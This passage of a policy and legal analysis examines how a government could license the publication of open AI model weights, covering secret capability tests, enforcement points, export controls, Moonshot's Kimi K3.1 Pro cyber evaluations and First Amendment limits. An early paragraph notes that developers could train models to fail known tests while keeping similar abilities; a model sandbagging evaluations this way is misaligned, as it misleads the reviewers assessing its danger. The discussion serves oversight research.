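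Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the classified threshold, and that outsiders can't comment on the criteria as they usually can on federal standards. A developer can ask the government about a model it is building, but by then it may have spent most of the model's budget. It also can't decide sensibly how much biology or hacking material to remove from the training data without knowing what result it has to achieve. Henry and Ottaviani's argument for fixing a standard in advance applies only if developers can see the standard.

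Secrecy protects the tests. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to fail them while leaving similar abilities intact. Attackers might also learn which weaknesses worry the government most. These risks justify hiding the questions, but not the subjects, the scoring method or the passing score.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple screen so developers know whether they face review. The screen would be based on computing power or capability. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. For open weights, the screen should measure capability. The government could publish practice questions of similar difficulty so developers could estimate their scores before applying.

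Keeping the tests secret would make appeals harder to arrange. A developer told only that its model failed can't show that a question was ambiguous, that a tool malfunctioned, or that the reviewers fine-tuned the model with more resources than the rules allowed. A court would have little to examine beyond the agency's assurance that it followed its own procedure. An AI regulator could borrow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of showing protected documents to some challengers, and let a lawyer and a technical expert with security clearances examine the failed tests for the developer.

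Small developers may not have anyone with a security clearance, and foreign developers may not be able to get clearances. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign company might hesitate to send its model to an American intelligence agency. The appeal panel should therefore be able to repeat the disputed test with new questions and its own staff. If the model passed, the panel could send the case back for a fresh decision without showing the developer the original questions.

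## What happens to weights released outside the regime?

A developer can avoid review, however good, by publishing its weights without applying for approval. Companies rarely market drugs, build reactors or run brokerages without it, because they would need help from other licensed businesses. Developers need much less help to publish weights, and the strongest published weights now come from China. If an American regulator refuses a release, it can therefore keep a dangerous ability from the public only until a foreign developer publishes equivalent weights.

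### Why evasion is hard for drugs, reactors and brokers

A company that wanted to sell an unapproved medicine in the United States would need doctors to prescribe it, pharmacies to stock it and insurers to pay for it. Doctors and pharmacists could lose their licences for helping, and insurers would have no reason to pay. Some people buy unapproved pills from foreign websites, but a company would struggle to reach as many Americans that way as the 20 million who took Vioxx, an approved drug made by Merck.

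Few companies produce the enriched uranium a reactor needs, and nobody may hold it in quantity without a licence. Only a handful of forges can make the largest steel reactor vessels, and a power plant is hard to hide. An unregistered broker can swindle people by telephone, but exchanges and clearing firms won't handle its trades.

Evaders in these industries also need continued supplies or access, such as a new prescription, more fuel, or another day of trading, so a regulator that discovers the evasion late can still end it by cutting them off. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs only hardware and electricity to keep using them.

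### Where a regulator could stop unapproved weights

| Enforcement point | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers and training clusters | Can slow or prevent the training of a large model | Can make heavy fine-tuning harder |
| Cloud providers | Can report large training runs to the regulator | Can refuse to run a banned model, if they recognize it |
| Hosting sites | Can hold an upload until the reviewer approves it | Can delete the files, though other copies remain |
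| Commercial users | Can promise to use only approved models | Can stop using the model, though criminals won't |

Regulators can intervene earliest at the training cluster, because a leading model needs thousands of advanced chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An American regulator could therefore monitor most of the world's capacity, but the Chinese share was evidently enough to train several strong open models.

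Cloud providers have some power over who uses a model after its weights are published, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold, so most people who want to run the model will have to rent computers. But cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run, and a criminal can rent abroad. The expense is also a weak deterrent. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

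A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where Moonshot published its weights, could check each large upload against a list of approved hashes. A list of banned hashes would be nearly useless, because changing a single number in the file produces a new hash. The site would also have to allow the many fine-tuned versions of approved models, perhaps by checking that their weights were close enough to the original's. This would stop careless developers and keep unapproved models away from casual users, but a determined developer could use a site in another country.

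Commercial users resemble the insurers in drug regulation. If American banks and hospitals could use only approved weights, a foreign developer seeking those customers would have a reason to apply. The incentive is weaker than for a drug company, because a developer earns little when someone else runs its free model. A ban on unapproved weights would also deprive defenders of useful tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach.

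### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of July's Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage after initial training on huge amounts of text. On one test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

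During this extra training, the model also became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

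It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

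Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that few developers make, but it designed the test itself and ran it on the model as released. Someone with a collection of hacking exercises could train a copy on the missing material. The new model also started from K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, despite the cuts.

Moonshot says open weights shouldn't push cyber capability beyond what already exists, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. This is a version of the added-risk standard, but comparing open weights with hosted models makes the baseline generous, because a host can monitor its users and cut them off. A reviewer who compared the model with public weights might still have approved it. Moonshot reports a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, so even the version without the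 cuts would have been within the 5-point tolerance used for Heron. A reviewer with an absolute limit could easily have refused both versions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model independently. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 is one of the two models Anthropic disabled on 12 June after the Commerce Department's order. Less than five months later, anyone could download the weights of a model that did about as well on those networks.

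### How much time a refusal gains

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and hosted models as the time since a hosted model first reached the open model's score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Since developers may have had equally good private models earlier, the true gap could be longer.

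Kimi's release was unusually close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have trailed the frontier in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 shortly before Moonshot published its new weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that this has broadly held.

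The measured gap depends on the test too. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers train their models for the public tests. A reviewer could reasonably plan for a gap of three to seven months, with the longer end more likely for hacking.

If a national reviewer refuses the world's most capable open model, the refusal can keep that model's abilities from the public for roughly the length of the gap. In the earlier worked example, review was no longer worthwhile once the chance of an equally harmful substitute passed 62%, so a refusal has to prevent at least 38% of the harm. Suppose a foreign substitute is certain to appear, and a dangerous model would do harm at a steady rate until defenders caught up. A three-month delay would then prevent enough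 harm only if defenders needed less than about eight months to catch up. With a six-month delay, they could take nearly 16 months.

This assumes that defenders start work at once, without waiting for the substitute to appear. A three-month delay would help more against hacking than against a new pathogen, because software fixes usually arrive sooner than vaccines.

If an American regulator refused to approve a model's release, it might not delay public access to that level of ability by even three months. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open model, on 1 December. On 3 December, Raschka found that Ergo was 177 days behind the best hosted models and about three months behind Kimi, a Chinese open model. Refusing Ergo would not have kept its general level of ability from the public, because stronger Chinese weights were already available. A refusal could still have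 been right if Ergo had a particular dangerous skill that Kimi lacked, so a reviewer should compare models on that skill rather than on a general index.

### Where export controls can work

Export controls can reach some foreign developers that a licensing law can't. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls work only at the right chokepoints. A government can require a licence to ship a chip or send secret weights abroad, but it gains almost nothing by requiring one for a file that people in every country already have.

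In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Chips are probably the best thing to control, since a developer needs them before it has anything to publish. But developers sometimes get restricted chips anyway. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips and of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. If he is right, Moonshot got part of its model's ability through an ordinary hosted service, which chip controls alone would not have prevented.

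Regulators could also restrict access to hosted models, but this is a clumsy control. The June order required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. A narrower rule could require hosts to look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale, which would hinder distillation without cutting off ordinary customers.

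All these controls slow foreign developers, which makes a domestic review more effective. If chip controls widened their lag from three months to six, then each time American regulators refused a leading model, they could keep its abilities from the public for twice as long.

### Should America publish more weights instead?

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, argues for more American open releases. Chinese models have become the default for developers who want weights they can modify, partly because American releases are occasional and unpredictable. The paper cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones. The institute is also concerned that the companies making the Chinese models are subject to Beijing's content rules.

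American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant this protection only to companies that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Congress has considered a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

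The antitrust proposal is compatible with pre-release review and would give developers something in return for submitting to it. It could also suit staged approval, if companies published older models whose hosted versions people had already used for months. It would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers can choose the most dangerous weights available, whoever made them. It would mainly benefit ordinary users, who would depend less on Chinese companies. A slow or unpredictable review could undo that benefit by leading American developers to give up on open releases.

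### Could countries accept each other's reviews?

Drug regulators already share some of their work. Since 2019 the FDA and regulators across the European Union have relied on each other's inspections of drug factories. Since 2024 Britain has offered a shorter review, about 60 days in simple cases, for drugs that one of seven trusted foreign regulators has approved, though it still makes its own decision.

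AI testers have begun to do something similar. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 on its servers and four days before the company's own deadline for publishing the weights. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying.

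The two agencies could test K3 before its weights were public because Moonshot had released the hosted version first. They couldn't delay the release of the weights, but even a few days' warning helps defenders. Sharing tests would spare developers repeating the same work in several countries, and small countries could use results they lack the resources to produce.

Countries take a greater risk by accepting each other's approvals for weights than for drugs. When the FDA approves a drug, French pharmacies still can't sell it, but if a developer publishes weights with American approval, people in France can download them the same day. If a developer could choose its regulator, the most lenient one would in effect decide for everyone.

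The worked example assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. A developer that applied to three regulators with a dangerous model would then get at least one approval 66% of the time, compared with 30% if it applied to only one. If two regulators both had to approve, 9% of dangerous models would get through, but 19% of safe ones would be rejected. The two-approval rule would be worth about 20.1 units per model, compared with 18.6 for one regulator and 14.6 if any one of three approvals were enough. Real reviewers would make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from a second approval would be smaller.

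Countries should therefore share test results freely and treat a refusal in one as a reason for the others to hold the release until they have examined it. This would not have stopped the release of K3.1 Pro unless China had taken part. Chinese authorities already have a say before a company launches a public AI service, so they could probably enforce a shared limit on dangerous weights if China agreed to one.

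## Could the US government lawfully require a licence to publish weights?

Congress could probably require a licence to publish the most dangerous weights, provided the law was narrow and gave developers a quick court hearing if they were refused. The president almost certainly couldn't impose that requirement alone. These are predictions, because no American court has decided whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers model weights. If it does, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, the kind of speech restriction that American judges trust least.

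### Why courts distrust licences to publish

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that forbids a communication before it happens. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will almost never block publication beforehand. When the penalty comes after publication, the public still hears the speech, and someone has to prove in court that it broke the law. A licence requirement makes everyone ask permission, including people with nothing harmful to say, and an official can silence them by not acting on their applications.

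In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people", and lawyers often treat that phrase as the test. Dangerous weights would easily meet the "irreparable" part, because nobody can recall them once they are published. It is harder to show that the damage would be "direct" and "immediate", because someone still has to download the model, modify it and use it to hurt people.

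The preference for penalties after publication also assumes that they can repair some of the harm. A newspaper can print a correction and compensate the person it libelled, but fining a developer leaves every copy of its weights in circulation.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish a licensing system from an order against a particular publication. Courts sometimes accept licensing systems with clear standards and quick procedures, so Mark and Scher expect that an approval regime for AI models could survive even if the First Amendment applies. They work for AI safety organizations and want the government to keep dangerous models off the market, but they discuss the legal risks openly.

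### Are weights speech?

The argument that weights are speech usually starts with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules treated encryption as a weapon, and the State Department refused to let him publish the program or his paper about it. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

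The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the court could rule, so the opinion has no legal force. Two other appeals courts soon agreed, however, that source code can be speech. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

Even if source code is speech, weights may not be. Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Programmers show each other source code to explain an idea, but even a skilled engineer can't learn much by reading billions of weights. Mark and Scher agree, but they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, when the panel in fact left that question open.

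Rozenshtein also answers the objection that weights are speech because researchers learn by studying them. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who argued that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone, but that if this made the padlock speech, everything would be speech.

Rozenshtein, writing with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, adds that nobody writes the weights, since a training process produces them, and that a model can give answers its developer has never thought of or would reject. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

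In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) disputes most of this, though only for language models. He classifies weights as data that encode an enormous collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can be expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ greatly from one trained only on MSNBC's, and Paradis sees that difference as a point of view. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) makes a similar argument about developers' choices of training data and guardrails, and adds that Americans have a right to receive a model's answers.

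Paradis is right that the First Amendment could protect weights even though people can't read them. People can't read the grooves of a record either, and the First Amendment protects the song. But the musician chooses what a record plays, while a model writes whatever its user asks for. The comparison with an editor is therefore weaker for a general-purpose model than for a newspaper, though it would be stronger for a model trained to argue for a cause.

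The law's target may matter more than whether weights count as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. A licence based on a model's ability to break into computers would fit that reasoning well, since the reviewer can watch the model do it. Biological risk fits less well, because the danger lies largely in written instructions that a person reads and follows. A court could easily see a limit on those instructions as a rule about the content of the model's output.

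### The gun-file ruling of 2026

The closest recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its parts. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, argued that the law violated its freedom of speech.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, quotes the main holding that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, anyone challenging a law that regulates code has to describe facts showing that the code communicates ideas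 in the regulated use, and the company, Defense Distributed, hadn't described enough of them.

The ruling helps a government that wants to license weights, because it puts the first burden on the developer. But a well-prepared developer could probably meet that burden by showing that researchers who study models' internals exchange weights to check each other's experiments, and by documenting the editorial choices in its training data. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even says the decision improves technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code.

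The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and said the appeals courts now disagree. The Court then told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, takes this as a sign that at least one justice is interested. A decision for the company would strengthen the argument that weights are speech, but it wouldn't settle how strictly a court should review a requirement to get a licence before publishing them.

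### Why drugs, reactors and brokers are different

Selling a pill or running a reactor is conduct, not speech. A drug company sends the FDA thousands of pages, but the FDA is approving the product, so the company usually can't defeat the requirement by calling it censorship. Free speech problems arise when the FDA regulates what people say about a drug. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a salesman's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses, although nobody doubted that the drug itself needed approval.

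Broker advertising is commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than other speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban misleading advertisements. It may restrict truthful ones for lawful products if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Court also suggested that the usual doctrine on prior restraint might not apply to advertising. FINRA can also point to its status as a private body, which Alpine Securities challenged on other grounds.

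The legal basis for FINRA's rule is limited even in finance. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the government tried to stop an unregistered adviser from publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court read the statute to exempt him, and three justices would have ruled that stopping him violated the First Amendment. Publishing weights for free is even less like advertising than publishing a newsletter, because it doesn't propose a sale. A rule modelled on FINRA's would be legally secure if it covered a developer's marketing claims, but not if it covered the weights.

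### How hard a court would look

How strictly judges examine a law depends on what it restricts. The last column of the table is a rough forecast for a licence covering only very dangerous weights.

| How the court sees the licence | What the government must show | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about a product | A rational link to a legitimate aim | Almost certainly |
| A rule about what software does, with a side effect on speech | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and little unnecessary restriction | Probably |
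| A rule about the content of speech | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored law | Possibly, with good evidence |
| An order against one publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Only if the danger is specific and well proven |

Mark and Scher think a licence requirement could survive even the third test, strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which a charity wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to groups the government had designated as terrorists. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proof that an attack was imminent.

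The comparison with *Holder* is helpful but imperfect, because the law in that case covered only help coordinated with known terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. A developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone, and most people who download them are harmless. The government would need evidence that a particular model gave dangerous people substantial help, which is one more reason to limit the licence requirement to models above a threshold of dangerous capability.

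A Chinese company such as Moonshot AI has little claim to First Amendment protection when it publishes weights from Beijing, but Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. If language models are speech, an American hosting site or its users could challenge an order to block Chinese weights even if Moonshot couldn't.

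### Turning the *Freedman* safeguards into a statute

Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a state board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state admitted that it would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure gave the censors too much power. The Court held that a board that wanted to ban a film had to decide promptly and then go to court and prove its case, and that the court had to rule quickly. Mark and Scher add that other cases require a licensing law to have clear standards.

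A content-neutral permit system, such as one for large events in a park, doesn't need all of these safeguards. A law on weights might qualify as content-neutral, but Congress shouldn't rely on that. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. This is good advice, since a court that found the safeguards missing could suspend the whole law, and developers could publish dangerous weights before Congress repaired it.

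| Safeguard | Feature of a weights-review law |
|---|---|
| Clear standard | A published limit on dangerous capability after fine-tuning, with a ban on considering a model's political opinions |
| Prompt decision | A deadline that starts when the application is complete and that the reviewer can extend only once |
| Quick judicial review | A duty on the agency to go to court if it wants a refusal to last, and a deadline for the judge |
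| Burden on the government | The developer supplies the files and test results, but the agency must prove that the model exceeds the limit |

The prompt decision is the hardest to arrange. In 1968 the Supreme Court found Chicago's film censorship process too slow because a case could take 50 to 57 days to reach a judge. The timetable proposed earlier for weights takes 60 days to reach a decision, or 90 if the developer appeals within the agency. Judges might allow more time for fine-tuning experiments than for watching a film, but the agency should go to court as soon as it refuses a licence, without waiting for the internal appeal. If the court ruled 30 days later, the ruling would come on day 90, rather than day 120 if the agency finished the appeal first. By day 120 the model could be about as far behind the frontier as the average open model.

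The safeguards also conflict with the earlier conclusion that dangerous weights should stay unpublished until the reviewer decides. Under *Freedman*, an agency can't keep a film off the screen by failing to act. A workable compromise would require an agency that was running late to ask a judge, before the deadline, for more time and to present evidence from its first tests. The weights would stay unpublished while the judge considered the request. If the agency didn't ask, the developer could publish. This is riskier than a rule that blocks release indefinitely, but a court could strike down the indefinite rule much more easily.

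The burden of proof creates a similar conflict, because drug companies and reactor builders have to prove that their products are safe. Congress could still require developers to submit a safety case and could reject incomplete applications. But once a complete application reached a judge, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous. It might not be able to refuse a model because the evidence was inconclusive, as the NRC did with Oklo's reactor.

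Judges would also need to see the tests. A secret threshold like the one under Executive Order 14409 is hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards. Publishing the passing score, as suggested earlier, would solve that problem, and judges could examine disputed results in private.

Replacing the licence with a disclosure requirement would avoid prior restraint but still raise First Amendment questions. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may also face challenges, with California as an early test case.

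### Why the president needs Congress

A president can use an executive order to direct how federal agencies use their existing powers. The order can't create a new duty for private companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

The June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licence. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order also cites no statute that could support one, and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statutory basis.

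An old, broadly worded statute probably wouldn't be enough to let an agency require a licence. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't use its general authority over power-plant emissions to push the country away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

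Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models would be a major question. CAISI's parent institute can set voluntary standards but has no power to enforce them. President Biden based the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, and nobody had challenged them in court by the time President Trump revoked the order. That act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, so using it to make companies report large training runs is already a stretch, and using it to stop them publishing the weights would be a much bigger one.

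A statute would also have to deal with the slowness of ordinary rulemaking. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time spent writing the rule and answering comments. Mark and Scher calculate that approval of a new form for collecting information can also take about seven months. They want Congress to exempt the AI regulator from these procedures.

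A complete exemption would be a mistake, because public comment is one of the few ways outsiders can notice a badly chosen limit. Congress could write the main standard into the statute and let the agency update its tests quickly and take comments afterwards. This would also make the statute's authority clearer.

### Do export controls fill the gap?

Export law is the most plausible existing authority for requiring a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send certain software abroad or to share certain technology with foreigners inside the United States. The government's action against Anthropic in June showed how quickly it can use export controls to take a hosted model offline.

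The department's regulations generally exclude software that anyone can freely download, and its abandoned 2025 rule on weights kept that exemption. The department could try to remove the exemption for dangerous models. But posting a file on a public website makes it available in every country, so requiring an export licence for that file would in effect require a licence to publish it in the United States. A court might well ask whether Congress had clearly approved such a requirement.

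The 2018 act also exempts most export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. This lets the government impose controls quickly, but it is a legal weakness if weights are speech. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit panel objected to the encryption rules partly because they set no firm deadline for a final decision and didn't allow an applicant to challenge a refusal in court. Export controls could therefore serve as an emergency measure against a particular model, or protect weights that a developer wants to keep secret, but they are a poor basis for a permanent system of reviewing open releases.

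### Atomic secrets

The Atomic Energy Act, which underlies reactor licences, also restricts information. Since 1946 it has treated data on the manufacture and use of nuclear weapons as secret from creation, even when a private scientist who has never worked for the government produces the data. Congress added data on the weapons' design in 1954. People call such data "born secret" because officials don't have to classify them first.

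The government tested this power in 1979, when a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered it not to, reasoning that a nuclear war could end the right to free speech. The magazine appealed, but a newspaper then published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article.

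This is a precedent for stopping a dangerous publication, but a weak one, because it is a single trial judge's decision that no higher court reviewed. The judge also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a reviewer of weights would have to use tests to predict the harm from release. Mark and Scher use atomic secrecy mainly as a model for classifying AI research, and concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

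Secrecy has also worked better for bombs than it probably would for weights. Someone with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, while someone with a model's weights needs only computers. A law that made dangerous weights born secret could expose an American developer to criminal charges, but it wouldn't bind a company in China. The law could even stop American researchers from studying a dangerous foreign model that criminals were already using. Congress would have a better case for classifying the reviewer's test questions and its notes on how to make a model more dangerous, which the government produces itself and has no need to publish.
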